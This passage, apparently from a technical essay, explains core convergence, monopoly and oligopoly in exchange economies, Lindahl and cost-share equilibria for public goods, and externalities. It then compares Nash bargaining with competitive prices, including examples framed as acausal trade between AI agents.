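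Shitovitz's theorem still holds here. If good 1 costs a third as much as good 2, the C's break even, the B's lose money and the monopolist gains it. But good 1 is much cheaper than in equilibrium, which hurts the monopolist more than the extra money helps. *Advantageous monopolies* (1977) proves that the monopolist cannot end up worse off than in equilibrium with one atom and one type of small trader if the core allocation treats the small traders equally, or if they all have the same homogeneous preferences. Preferences are homogeneous if scaling two bundles by the same factor never changes which one a trader prefers.

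A monopolist who sets prices can never do worse than in competitive equilibrium, because it can always charge the competitive price. Aumann concluded that "the game-theoretic notion of core is not the proper vehicle" for explaining a monopolist's advantage (quoted in Busetto, Codognato and colleagues, 2025, *Monopoly in Bilateral Exchange*).

The core can also give a monopolist more than monopoly pricing does. In an example from Busetto and colleagues, the monopolist owns one unit of good 1 and has utility $x/2 + \sqrt{y}$, and each small trader owns one unit of good 2 and has utility $\sqrt{x} + y$.

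| Outcome | Monopolist's utility | Small trader's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 0.815 | 1.397 |
| Monopoly price | 0.875 | 1.250 |
| Best core allocation for the monopolist | 1.095 | 1.000 |

The small traders have a utility of 1 without trading, so in the last row the monopolist takes the entire gain. To do this, the monopolist must offer everyone a fixed, take-it-or-leave-it package. If the monopolist sets a single price instead, buyers choose how much to buy and keep part of the gain. The monopoly price also leaves some gains from trade unrealized, so the outcome isn't in the core.

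I think Aumann's criticism is right, but it applies to the core as a prediction of how much a monopolist gets. The core still shows who can be replaced, and in all these examples the monopolist cannot be. It doesn't determine how the monopolist and the small traders will divide the gains, so a further rule is needed. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (1999) use a version of the nucleolus, a rule that selects the outcome where the strongest complaint of any coalition is as weak as possible. In their markets, where every atom controls the supply of some good, this is the centre of the part of the core that treats the monopolists equally. In the square-root example with one seller, the centre of the core is $T = 3/4$, halfway between the competitive outcome and full extraction.

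### Should two sellers behave competitively?

Economists since Antoine Augustin Cournot, who published a theory of competition among a few sellers in 1838, have expected two large sellers to hold back some of their supply to keep the price up. Suppose there are $k$ equal sellers in the square-root example, each with $1/k$ units of good 1, and each decides independently how much to sell. The small traders always spend half of their good 2, or half a unit in total, whatever the price. With two sellers, one who sells $e$ while the other sells $e'$ gets utility

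$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - e\right) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{e}{e + e'}}.$$

When two sellers each sell 1/6 of a unit, neither wants to change how much they sell. In the competitive equilibrium, each would sell 1/4 of a unit. With $k$ sellers, the total sold is $(k-1)/(2k-1)$ units.

| Number of sellers | Price of good 1 in the core | Price when sellers choose quantities | Small trader's utility when sellers choose quantities |
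|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.408 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.471 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.056 | 0.487 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.005 | 0.499 |

The sellers' advantage fades gradually in Cournot's theory, whereas in the core it disappears completely with the arrival of the second seller.

Okuno, Postlewaite and Roberts (1980), in *Oligopoly and Competition in Large Markets*, found the core result so counterintuitive that they proposed a different solution concept. They wrote that "one might object to the use of the core as the solution concept" instead of giving up the model of atoms and small traders (quoted in Busetto, Codognato and colleagues, 2023, *Antitrust in the Edgeworth Box*). They studied a game in which all traders choose independently how much to offer. Small traders have no influence on prices in this game, but the outcome is never competitive if two identical atoms each end up with some of both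 goods.

Codognato and colleagues showed that in markets where each trader starts with only one of two goods, the outcome of such a game is competitive if and only if every atom ends up with none of one good. This happens, for example, when all the large sellers choose to sell everything they have. Having many atoms doesn't guarantee a competitive outcome. *Noncooperative Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, by Busetto, Codognato and Ghosal, gives an example with infinitely many atoms where no outcome of the game is competitive.

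The two theories give different results because they allow different deals. In Cournot's market, a seller who sells more lowers the price of everything they sell. Under the core, a seller can make a separate deal with certain buyers, exclude everyone else and leave the terms of other deals unchanged. With two sellers, the traders' total utility in Cournot's outcome is 0.986 out of a possible 1. This outcome is not in the core because the traders could agree on further sales and all share the remaining 0.014.

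HET Website illustrates the core's assumptions with two hotels, one with 100 rooms at \$100 and one with three equally good rooms at \$50. The small hotel is full, but the large one still cannot ignore it. The small hotel can drop its three guests and offer their rooms at \$70 to three guests of the large one. This is enough to block the arrangement, even though the large hotel could then take in the guests who lost their rooms.

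The square-root example shows how little the large seller may lose. Suppose one atom owns 99 percent of good 1, another owns 1 percent, and $T = 0.6$. The small atom does best by leaving with about 1.6 percent of the buyers. If the large atom then keeps trading with the remaining buyers and keeps them as well off as before, its utility falls by only a tenth of a percent. Matching the competitive terms for everyone would lower its utility by a sixth. A large seller in this position would probably rather tolerate the rival.

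Shitovitz's theorem is therefore most convincing where large traders negotiate exclusive contracts with individual customers and a rival can serve a large part of the market. It is much less convincing for sellers who post one price to everyone or whose only competitors are tiny.

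## Public goods and externalities

In an exchange economy, what one trader consumes is no longer available to anyone else. A *public good*, such as street lighting or scientific knowledge, benefits everyone at once. If many distant agents all value the same thing, it is a public good for them too. An *externality* is a direct effect of one person's actions on others that no trade between them covers, such as smoke from a neighbour's chimney. Core convergence depends on coalitions being able to leave and do almost as well on their own. With a public good, a coalition that leaves may lose most of its gains, and with externalities, how well it does also depends on what outsiders do.

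### Lindahl equilibrium

Suppose there is one private good, and people can turn each unit of it into one unit of a public good. Everyone gets the same quantity $y$ of the public good, but at a single market price people with different tastes would want different quantities. In a *Lindahl equilibrium*, each person $i$ therefore faces a personal price $q_i$. These prices add up to the cost of a unit,

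$$\sum_i q_i = 1,$$

and when each person picks the best combination of private good $x_i$ and public good $y$ that satisfies $x_i + q_i y \le \omega_i$, they all pick the same $y$.

*Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods* (Foley, 1970) showed that Lindahl equilibria are in the core. Under Foley's strict definition of blocking, a coalition that leaves can use only the public good it produces from its own resources.

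The proof resembles the one for competitive equilibria. Suppose a coalition $S$ could make all its members better off with private bundles $x_i'$ and a quantity $y'$ of the public good. Each member must prefer something they could not afford in equilibrium, so adding up their budgets gives

$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i' + \Big(\sum_{i \in S} q_i\Big) y' \;>\; \sum_{i \in S} \omega_i.$$

But the coalition has to produce all of $y'$ from its members' endowments, so $\sum_{i \in S} x_i' + y' \le \sum_{i \in S} \omega_i$. Since the members' prices add up to at most 1, the two statements contradict each other.

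In an exchange economy, the two sides of the corresponding step are equal in value, but with a public good they differ by $(1 - \sum_{i \in S} q_i)\,y'$, the part of the cost that outsiders would have paid. A coalition that leaves loses this contribution, so it may be unable to block even when its members pay much more than their Lindahl taxes.

### A core that does not narrow

Let $n$ people have utility $x + 2\sqrt{y}$, and let each own at least $2n$ units of the private good. A coalition of $s$ people does best by choosing $y$ to maximize $2s\sqrt{y} - y$. The solution is $y = s^2$, which gives the coalition a total surplus of

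$$2s \cdot s - s^2 = s^2.$$

At the Lindahl equilibrium, everyone faces a price of $1/n$ and chooses $y = n^2$. Each person pays $n$ and gains $2n - n = n$.

Now divide the people into two equal groups, and let the members of one gain $g_A$ each and the members of the other $g_B$ each. Efficiency requires $g_A + g_B = 2n$. Either group could leave and secure $(n/2)^2$, or $n/2$ per head, so neither can get less than that in the core. No other coalition sets a tighter limit. With $a$ members of one group and $b$ of the other, a coalition has

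$$a g_A + b g_B - (a+b)^2$$

more than it could get alone. This expression is concave in $a$ and $b$, so it is smallest when each group is entirely in the coalition or entirely out of it. The core therefore allows every $g_A$ from $n/2$ to $3n/2$.

| People | Gain per head at the Lindahl equilibrium | Gain per head if ten people leave | Gain per head if half leave | Range in the core for one group |
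|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 to 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 50 to 150 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 500 to 1,500 |

The better-off group can gain up to three times as much per head as the other, whether there are 20 people or a million. In the square-root example, 27 traders could block a share of $t = 0.49$ in any economy large enough to contain them. Here a group of 27 can secure only 27 per head, which becomes a weaker threat as more people share the cost of the public good.

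Equal treatment fails as well. One core allocation gives the first person a gain of 1, the second 3, the third 5, and so on up to $2n - 1$. Any $s$ people then together gain at least $1 + 3 + \dots + (2s-1) = s^2$, which is all they could get by leaving. In the Debreu–Scarf proof, the worst-off traders of each type could leave together and give each member the average bundle of their type. But with a public good, the worse-off half of the population can produce only a quarter of the total surplus on its own.

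The example requires people in larger economies to be richer, because the Lindahl tax is $n$. A version with fixed endowments has the same kind of core. Suppose everyone owns one unit of the private good and has the square-root preferences of the earlier example, but with a public good in place of good 2. Squaring a utility function does not change how it ranks bundles, so we can write utility as $xy$. A coalition of $s$ people does best by spending half its resources on the public good, which gives a total utility of $(s/2)(s/2) = s^2/4$. It can divide this total in any way by dividing the remaining private good. Every coalition can therefore secure a quarter of what it could before. For every even $n$, members of one group can keep anything from 1/4 to 3/4 of a unit of the private good in the core. At the Lindahl equilibrium, everyone keeps 1/2.

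### Prices that vary with quantity

The other core allocations also have a kind of price system. Shlomo Weber and Hans Wiesmeth proved in *The equivalence of core and cost share equilibria in an economy* (1992) that, with one private and one public good, the core consists of the *cost share equilibria*. In such an equilibrium, each person faces a schedule of payments for each quantity of the public good, the payments add up to its cost, and everyone prefers the same quantity. A Lindahl equilibrium is the special case in which each person's payment is proportional to the quantity.

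In the first example with 100 people, the efficient quantity is 10,000 units. Suppose 50 favoured people pay nothing for the first 5,000 units and 0.01 each for every unit after that, while the other 50 each pay 0.02 per unit for the first 5,000 and 0.01 after that. At 10,000 units, each favoured person pays 50 and has a net gain of 150, while each of the others pays 150 and has a net gain of 50. Nobody prefers another quantity. The less favoured group is just willing to stay, because it would do equally well by leaving and producing 2,500 units on its own.

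All 100 people pay the same for an extra unit, and the groups differ only in who pays for the first units. Traders who face such unfavourable terms in a large exchange economy can find other partners, but with a public good the only alternative is to produce it with fewer people.

### A continuum of people

Muench (1972), in *The core and the Lindahl equilibrium of an economy*, gave an example in which the core differs from the set of Lindahl equilibria even with a continuum of people. The first example above also has a continuum version, in which the population is an interval of length 1, with the same utility function and 2 units of the private good per person. A coalition with a share $\mu$ of the population can secure a surplus of $\mu^2$. The Lindahl equilibrium gives everyone a gain of 1, but in the core, half the population can gain anything from 1/2 to 3/2 per head. Blocking coalitions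 can be arbitrarily small in Aumann's exchange economies, whereas here a thousandth of the population can secure only a millionth of the surplus.

The failure is related to the number of goods. Foley treated each person's use of a public good as a separate private good that only that person buys, and required producers to supply all these private goods in equal amounts. Each new person then adds a new good to the economy. Hammond explains that an economy with a continuum of people therefore has a continuum of goods. Core theorems for exchange economies generally need many more traders than goods, which is impossible if the two grow together.

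Conley (1992), in *Convergence Theorems on the Core of a Public Goods Economy*, doubts that a continuum is even the right idealization. Each person consumes an infinitesimal amount of the private good but the entire public good, and it is unclear which large finite economy such an allocation represents. The finite cases fail too, however. Allouch (2010), in *A core-equilibrium convergence in a public goods economy*, lists robust examples of non-convergence by Milleron in 1972, by Champsaur, Roberts and Rosenthal in 1975, and by Buchholz and Peters in 2007, and concludes that convergence is the exception. (Milleron enlarged the economy by a different method from Debreu and Scarf's, as Wooders (1983), in *The Epsilon Core of a Large Replica Game*, points out.)

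In the exchange version of the square-root example, the Shapley value approaches the competitive outcome. With public goods, it can lie outside the core. *Core and value for a public-goods economy* (Aumann, Gardner and Rosenthal, 1977) gives an example of this with a continuum of people.

### When more of the public good hardly matters

Conley looked for conditions on people's preferences under which the core does converge. The Lindahl equilibrium usually changes as the population grows, so convergence here means that, for any fixed amount, the proportion of people whose payments differ from their Lindahl taxes by more than that amount goes to zero.

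One sufficient condition is *asymptotic satiation*. For any fraction $\sigma$, such as one half, the amount of private good that a person would give up to have $y$ instead of $\sigma y$ must go to zero as $y$ grows. Conley's example is cable television. Someone with ten channels might pay a lot for ten more, but someone with a thousand would hardly care about another thousand. The preferences $x + 2\sqrt{y}$ violate the condition, because a person would give up $0.586\sqrt{y}$ to go from $y/2$ to $y$, and this grows without limit. Utility $xy$ also violates it, because a person would always give up half of their private good for such a doubling.

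The utility function $x - e^{-y}$, which Conley takes from Wooders, satisfies this condition. With it, a coalition of $s$ people produces $\ln s$ units of the public good and gains a total of $s - 1 - \ln s$ compared with producing none.

| People | Lowest gain per head for half the people | Gain per head at the Lindahl equilibrium | Highest gain per head for half the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.478 | 0.670 | 0.861 |
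| 100 | 0.902 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| 1,000 | 0.9856 | 0.9921 | 0.9986 |

With 1,000 people, half of them can leave and still get almost the full benefit of the public good. Conley's proof generalizes this. If a fixed fraction of the population pays at least $\varepsilon$ too much, these people can leave, each pay a little less, and still collect a fixed fraction of everyone's total payments. They can afford that fraction of the public good, which is almost as good as the full amount, so they all gain. Many people can't pay much too little either. Lindahl taxes go to zero under this condition, so anyone who paid $\varepsilon$ less would be receiving a subsidy, and the others would do better to expel them.

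The core also converges to the Lindahl equilibrium under the opposite condition, *strict nonsatiation*, which means that the value of an extra unit of the public good, measured in private good, never falls below some positive number. Suppose everyone owns one unit of the private good and has utility $x + y/100$. If more than 100 people still hold some private good, they can all gain by converting a little more of it. So in the core at most 100 people keep any, and in a population of a million almost everyone contributes everything, as in the Lindahl equilibrium. The first example of this section would turn out much the same if endowments were fixed, because the Lindahl tax would soon exceed what anybody owns.

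Conley admits that such tastes might suit a utopian community but not most people. The result is mainly interesting because convergence comes from very large returns to group size, for which Conley knows of no parallel in economies with only private goods. Most preferences lie between the two extremes. Conley reports that the core generically fails to converge in a simpler model with one private good, one public good and transferable utility.

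Allouch studies people who get a *warm glow* from giving, meaning that they care about their own contribution as well as the total. The condition is that once others give enough, further gifts from them make no difference to a person's utility, but the person's own gift still does. For example, someone who gives 100 dollars to a charity that collects millions may care more about having given than about the effect of the money. The contribution is then like a private purchase. Allouch shows that, from some number of replicas onwards, the core shrinks, and the allocations that remain in the core of every larger replica are those with suitable prices. Unlike Conley's first condition, Allouch's allows people to always want to give more themselves.

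### Local public goods

Many public goods serve only a limited number of people. Suppose that at most ten people can share the public good in the first example, as with a small swimming pool, but that any group can build its own. Ten people can secure a surplus of 100, and a larger group cannot get more per person.

With exactly ten people, the core still allows half of them to get anywhere from 5 to 15 each. With twenty, everyone must get exactly 10. The ten worst-off people would leave if they had less than 100 between them, and the total is 200, so the ten best-off can have no more than 100. The same is true of every larger multiple of ten. Adding people now creates rival groups instead of spreading the cost of one public good more widely.

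If there are more than ten people and their number is not a multiple of ten, the core is empty. With 25 people, the best arrangement is two groups of ten and one of five, for a total of 225, but a core allocation would need at least 10 per person. In a large population the mismatch hardly matters. With 1,005 people, the total is 10,025, and if everyone gets an equal share, ten people who leave together gain only about 0.025 each.

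Wooders proved that such approximate cores exist in a broad class of large replica games. The main condition is *per-capita boundedness*, which in games with transferable utility means that the average payoff stays bounded as the population grows. Here the average never exceeds 10, whereas with a pure public good it was $n$. When there are enough people of each type, this condition is equivalent to *small group effectiveness*, which means that groups of bounded size can realize almost all the gains from cooperation.

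*Anonymous Price Taking Equilibrium in Tiebout Economies with a Continuum of Agents* (Allouch, Conley and Wooders, 2007) studies core equivalence for local public goods. The title refers to Charles Tiebout's idea that people choose among communities much as they choose among products. The results apply to swimming pools and schools, but not to a stable climate, because people can't choose a different one.

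### Lower costs for those who leave

Another approach keeps pure public goods and changes the definition of blocking. Graziano, Pesce and Romaniello (2021), in *Two characterizations of Cost Share Equilibria*, require a coalition to cover only a specified share of a public project's cost. If everyone's share in the first example is $1/n$, a coalition of $s$ people chooses $y$ to maximize

$$2s\sqrt{y} - \frac{s}{n}\,y,$$

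which gives it a surplus of $sn$, or $n$ per head. Everyone must then get the Lindahl gain of $n$, so the core contains only that outcome.

More generally, Graziano and colleagues let people join a coalition with a fraction of their resources, as in the fuzzy core. They fix a rule for dividing costs, which can vary from project to project, and prove that the allocations no such coalition can block are exactly the cost share equilibria under that rule. The result still holds if we consider only coalitions in which everybody participates to some degree. In exchange economies, these participation rates can all be arbitrarily close to 1, but with public projects they cannot. The projects need not be quantities of anything, and could be alternative laws or safety standards. *Characterizations of equilibrium allocations in an economy with public goods* (2025) proves a core equivalence result for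 economies with public projects, finitely many people and infinitely many private goods.

These theorems depend on the rule for sharing costs but do not determine which rule people will adopt. The schedules that gave one group a gain of 150 and the other 50 are also a permissible rule, under which the unequal outcome is an equilibrium. If two people must pay fixed shares of 1/4 and 3/4, no outcome is stable, because by the same calculation as before they could secure 4 and 4/3 by each acting alone, but only 4 is available in total. The definition makes most sense if outsiders keep paying their part of the cost, which is doubtful if the coalition has left.

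### What outsiders do

With externalities, unlike in an exchange economy, what a coalition can gain by leaving depends on what the others do next. Suppose one of the 100 people in the first example leaves, and the other 99 produce $99^2$ units of the public good, the amount that is best for them. If the person who left can use these units for free, they gain 198 instead of 100. If everyone could count on this, everyone would have to get at least 198 in the core, but the average is only 100, so the core would be empty. Foley's rule prevents this by excluding those who leave from the public good the others produce.

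Someone who stayed but claimed to have no use for the public good would, if believed, gain the same 198, because their Lindahl price would be zero. Hammond observes that a continuum model can formally avoid this *free-rider problem*, but that the solution does not work even approximately in large finite economies.

A less generous assumption is that outsiders stop cooperating and each acts in their own interest. If two or more people leave together and produce their preferred amount, no outsider will add to it, because a person acting alone values an extra unit at less than it costs. The coalition therefore gets $s^2$, as under Foley's rule. For pollution between countries, *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities* proves that the core is not empty under one plausible assumption about outsiders. The proof constructs a plan for reducing emissions, with payments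 between countries, that no group of countries would want to leave.

Harmful externalities can empty the core even when outsiders do as much harm as they can to any group that leaves. *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (Shapley and Shubik 1969) shows this with a garbage game, in which each person has a bag of garbage to dump in somebody's yard and nobody can keep other people's garbage out. With three people, any two can dump both their bags on the third, who can retaliate with only one. In any core outcome, then, each pair has at most one bag between them. Adding up the three pairs counts every yard twice, so the three yards together could hold at most one and a half bags. But there are three bags, so the core is empty.

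The problem gets worse with more people. Among 1,000 people, any 999 can ensure that they get only one bag between them. An outcome in the core would therefore have to leave each person with at least 999 of the 1,000 bags, which is impossible.

If people had the right to refuse garbage, everyone would keep their own bag and no coalition could improve on that. Hammond notes that fully defining an equilibrium with externalities requires specifying the property rights, such as whether polluters may pollute freely or must pay for the damage.

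### Externalities too large for anyone to change

There is a positive result for externalities that no individual can noticeably affect. Hammond (1994) calls these *widespread* in *Four Characterizations of Constrained Pareto Efficiency in Continuum Economies with Widespread Externalities*. Greenhouse gases and city traffic are his examples, while noise within a family does not qualify.

Hammond, Kaneko and Wooders (1989), in *Continuum economies with finite coalitions*, use a continuum of people but allow only finite coalitions to block. The allocations that no such coalition can block form the *f-core*. A finite coalition has measure zero, so it leaves total pollution unchanged, and there is no need to guess how outsiders will respond. They prove that the f-core coincides with the set of *Nash–Walrasian equilibria*, in which people trade at market prices and take the total externality as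 given. An earlier version, *Mass-Economies with Vital Small Coalitions*, notes that Aumann's core is hard to define in this setting. His coalitions have positive measure and can change the total, so what they can achieve again depends on what outsiders do.

Hammond (1998), in *On f-Core Equivalence with General Widespread Externalities*, extends the result to externalities that do not arise from trade. The proof follows Aumann's, but forms the blocking coalition from a finite number of people in each group. It generally establishes only a quasi-equilibrium, and as in the Debreu–Scarf theorem, a full equilibrium requires further assumptions. The model is also relevant to finite economies. Wooders (2014), in *Coalitions and Clubs*, reports that Kaneko and Wooders showed that it is the limit of large economies with relatively small coalitions.

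Suppose, for example, that good 1 in the square-root example is fuel, that half the people are A's and half are B's, and that everyone's utility is

$$\sqrt{xy} - z,$$

where $x$ is the fuel a person burns and $z$ is the average amount burned per head. At equal prices, everyone burns half a unit of fuel and consumes half a unit of good 2. The smoke cancels the benefit exactly, so everyone's utility is $1/2 - 1/2 = 0$. No finite coalition can improve on this, because burning less would cost its members something and leave $z$ unchanged. But if everyone burned only 1/8 of a unit, utility would be $1/4 - 1/8 = 1/8$ for all.

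The f-core can thus contain outcomes that everybody would like to change together. Hammond proves that such equilibria have a limited form of efficiency, in that finite groups cannot improve on them even if their members also change how much they pollute. A pollution tax or a market in permits can then ensure that people reach any given total amount of pollution at the lowest cost. Someone still has to choose the total, which is itself a public good problem.

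In the fuel example, suppose a government issues permits for a quarter of the fuel. If the A's own the permits, trade at market prices gives everyone a utility of 1/8. If the B's own them, the A's have nothing to sell, because fuel without a permit is worthless. Each B then gets 3/8 and each A gets −1/8, which is less than the A's had when nobody limited the smoke. The market determines the price of a permit, but not how many permits there are or who owns them.

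## How a competitive price differs from a bargained split

Competition doesn't determine how two traders divide their gains, or how a monopolist and its customers divide theirs. For these cases, economists often use a rule that John Nash published in 1950, and Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, suggests it as a focal point for agents who practise ECL. The rule gives the same split as the market in the simplest cases, but can give a very different one when one side outnumbers the other.

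### The Nash bargaining solution

A bargaining problem consists of a set of utility pairs $(u_1, u_2)$ that two players can reach by agreement and a *disagreement point* $(d_1, d_2)$, the payoffs they get if they don't agree. The players can agree on lotteries, so the set is convex. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the pair that maximizes the product of their gains,

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

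among the pairs that leave neither player worse off than disagreement.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived this formula from four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: no other feasible outcome is better for both players.
- *Scale invariance*: measuring a player's utility in different units, or from a different zero, doesn't change the outcome.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping the players leaves the set of possible gains unchanged, they gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
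- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing options that the players would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

For the proof, set the disagreement point to zero and choose units so that the product is largest at $(1, 1)$. No feasible point can then have $u_1 + u_2 > 2$, because a small step towards it from $(1, 1)$ would raise the product. The feasible set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the players and has one side on the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$. If the whole square were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would select $(1, 1)$. By the last condition, removing the infeasible parts of the square does not change the choice.

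In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, each in his own units. Market prices would lead to the same trade. Suppose the book costs 4, the whip and the bat 2 each, the ball 1, the pen 4.5, the toy 1.8 and the knife 2.7, while the box that Bill keeps costs 1.8 and the hat that Jack keeps costs 2. Both sides of the trade are then worth 9, and neither man could afford anything he would prefer.

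The competitive outcome and the bargained split also coincide in the square-root example with equal numbers of each type. With one trader of each type, disagreement gives both zero, and the product of their gains, $t(1-t)$, is largest at $t = 1/2$. With $n$ traders of each type, maximizing the product of everyone's gains still gives each trader 1/2, which is the competitive outcome and belongs to the core for every $n$.

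### Two A's for every B

Now let there be two A's and one B, who can share a total utility of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$ in any way they like.

At market prices, good 2 costs twice as much as good 1, so B is twice as rich as each A. B gets half of both goods and each A gets a quarter. Nash bargaining among all three instead splits the total equally, because an equal split maximizes the product $u_1 u_2 u_3$.

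| | Each A's share of the goods | B's share of the goods | Each A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.354 | 0.707 |
| Nash bargaining | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.471 | 0.471 |

The equal split isn't in the core. One A and the B have 0.943 between them, but could leave together and share 1.

Copying everyone makes the conflict sharper. With $2n$ A's and $n$ B's, the same calculation as for equal numbers shows that for $n \ge 2$, an A's utility $u$ in the core satisfies

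$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{(2n-1)/(n-1)}} \;\le\; u \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{(2n-1)/n}}.$$

Both limits approach $1/(2\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.354$, the competitive utility.

| A's and B's | An A's utility in the core | A B's utility in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0 to 0.414 | 0.586 to 1.414 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.318 to 0.379 | 0.656 to 0.779 |
| 20 and 10 | 0.349 to 0.358 | 0.698 to 0.717 |
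| 200 and 100 | 0.3531 to 0.3540 | 0.7062 to 0.7080 |

The Nash split stays at 0.471 for everyone, whatever the size of the economy, so one A and one B can always block it.

Adding more A's helps a B under market pricing but hurts it under Nash bargaining. With one A and one B, both rules give the B a utility of 0.5. When a second A arrives with another unit of good 1, the B's utility rises to 0.707 under market pricing, because good 2 is now relatively scarce. Under Nash bargaining it falls to 0.471, because one more person shares the goods.

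### Scarcity and head count

Nash describes a bargaining problem only in terms of utilities. In his description, the two A's and the B can share 1.414 if all three agree and get nothing otherwise. This makes the three interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal gains. The description leaves out who owns the scarce good and what two of them could do without the third. With only two players, there are no such smaller groups to consider.

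The symmetry condition thus gives each person a share for being a player. If the B's unit of good 2 belonged to ten people instead of one, Nash bargaining would give those ten 10/12 of the goods, while the market would still give them half in total. Without the symmetry condition, Nash's other conditions allow any rule that maximizes a weighted product $u_1^{\alpha} u_2^{1-\alpha}$ of the gains. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that these are exactly the rules that arise from replicating the players in a symmetric bargain.

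Weights could also reproduce the market outcome. In the two-to-one example, they would be 1/4 for each A and 1/2 for the B. But these are the traders' shares of total wealth at market prices, so finding them requires solving for the market equilibrium first.

The equal split can be blocked by a coalition, yet it satisfies a condition due to Terje Lensberg that Treutlein finds very appealing. The condition requires that if some players' payoffs are fixed and the rest renegotiate over what remains, they settle on the same payoffs as before. If one A's payoff is fixed at 0.471, the other A and the B have 0.943 to divide, which they again split equally. This assumes that the first A still contributes a unit of good 1 in return for 0.471. If the other A and the B form a blocking coalition, they give up that contribution but keep everything they produce, and here they do better.

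The same conflict arises in models of ECL, where agents may contribute very unequally. Treutlein gives an example with three agents who each get 3 if all of them pursue only their own goals. Agents 1 and 2 can help others while giving up little themselves, but agent 3 is bad at helping them. The Nash bargaining solution gives the three agents 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, so the least useful agent gains the most. Agents 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so the Nash bargaining solution lies outside the core. The core isn't empty, since it includes the outcome $(5, 5, 3)$. Treutlein objects to the many-player version of symmetry because the relative size of contributions seems to matter for fairness.

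The equal split among many players also has less support as a prediction. When two bargainers take turns making offers, their agreement approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the risk of a breakdown between offers goes to zero, according to work that Treutlein cites. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that Nash's axioms extend to any number of players, but that no non-cooperative model of bargaining among more than two has become standard.

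### Supply and demand for utility

One argument about acausal trade, by contrast, derives the Nash bargaining solution from supply and demand. Suppose Alice and Bob are AIs, and Alice wants apples while Bob wants oranges. Alice can produce 4 oranges by giving up 3 apples, and Bob can produce 4 apples by giving up 3 oranges. If both do this for each other, Alice has a net gain of one apple and Bob has a net gain of one orange. Alice demands apples and offers oranges in exchange, Bob supplies the apples, and the trade should occur where the supply and demand curves meet.

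The argument turns this into two conditions on the gains $x$ for Alice and $y$ for Bob. There must be a price $p$, the value of one unit of Alice's utility in units of Bob's, such that:

- *The books balance*: the two gains have equal value, so $px = y$.
- *The outcome maximizes value*: every feasible pair of gains $(x', y')$ satisfies $px' + y' \le px + y$.

If both agents gain something, such a price exists exactly when the outcome is the Nash bargaining solution. The first condition gives $p = y/x$. Putting this into the second and dividing by $y$ gives

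$$\frac{x'}{x} + \frac{y'}{y} \le 2.$$

Two nonnegative numbers that add up to at most 2 have a product of at most 1, so $x'y' \le xy$, and no other outcome has a larger product of gains. Conversely, start at the Nash bargaining solution and move a small fraction of the way towards another feasible point, which the agents can do with a lottery. The product changes at the rate

$$y(x' - x) + x(y' - y),$$

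which can't be positive at a maximum. Dividing by $x$ gives the second condition with $p = y/x$.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that acausal traders would reach a competitive equilibrium, because $p$ is a price for utility gains. In an ordinary market, the goods Alice delivers must be worth as much as the goods Bob delivers. The theorem instead compares their gains after costs. This makes no difference in the original example, because the agents' positions are symmetric.

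Suppose, though, that Bob has to give up only one orange to produce 4 apples. At any price between 1/4 and 4/3 oranges per apple, both agents want to produce as much as they can for the other. Four apples then trade for four oranges, so the competitive price is one orange per apple. Alice gains 1 apple and Bob gains 3 oranges. Under Nash bargaining, Alice delivers only about 3.17 oranges for the same 4 apples, which raises Alice's gain to 1.625 apples and lowers Bob's to 2.17 oranges. The price of utility is then 4/3 oranges per apple, which makes Alice's gain worth $1.625 \times 4/3 \approx 2.17$ oranges, the same as Bob's. But at that price the 4 apples Bob delivers are worth 5.33 oranges, more than the 3.17 Alice delivers in return. Bob's low costs benefit only Bob in the competitive market, whereas under Nash bargaining Alice gets part of the benefit.

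Attitudes to risk can also separate the competitive price from the Nash split, even when there are equal numbers of each type. In the square-root example with one A and one B, replacing A's utility with its square root makes A more reluctant to gamble. A still ranks all bundles of goods in the same order, so the competitive outcome remains $t = 1/2$. But the product of gains is now $\sqrt{t}\,(1-t)$, which is largest at $t = 1/3$. With $n$ traders of each type, the core converges to one half as $n$ grows, while the Nash split stays at one third.

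A bargaining rule can avoid this if the bargaining problem describes the goods as well as the utilities. *Competitive equilibrium as a bargaining solution* specifies the resources, each party's preferences over bundles, and the bundle each would have if bargaining failed. The solution doesn't depend on which utility functions represent the preferences.

Even two people can reach market prices by bargaining, if they follow suitable rules. In *Walrasian Bargaining*, Yildiz has one party propose prices. The other either chooses how much to trade at those prices or rejects the offer. Under certain conditions, the outcome approaches the competitive equilibrium as the parties become very patient. In *Competitive Bargaining Equilibrium*, Davila and Eeckhout get a similar result for any standard exchange economy when the parties bargain over both prices and the maximum quantities to trade.

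### Prices for many people's utilities

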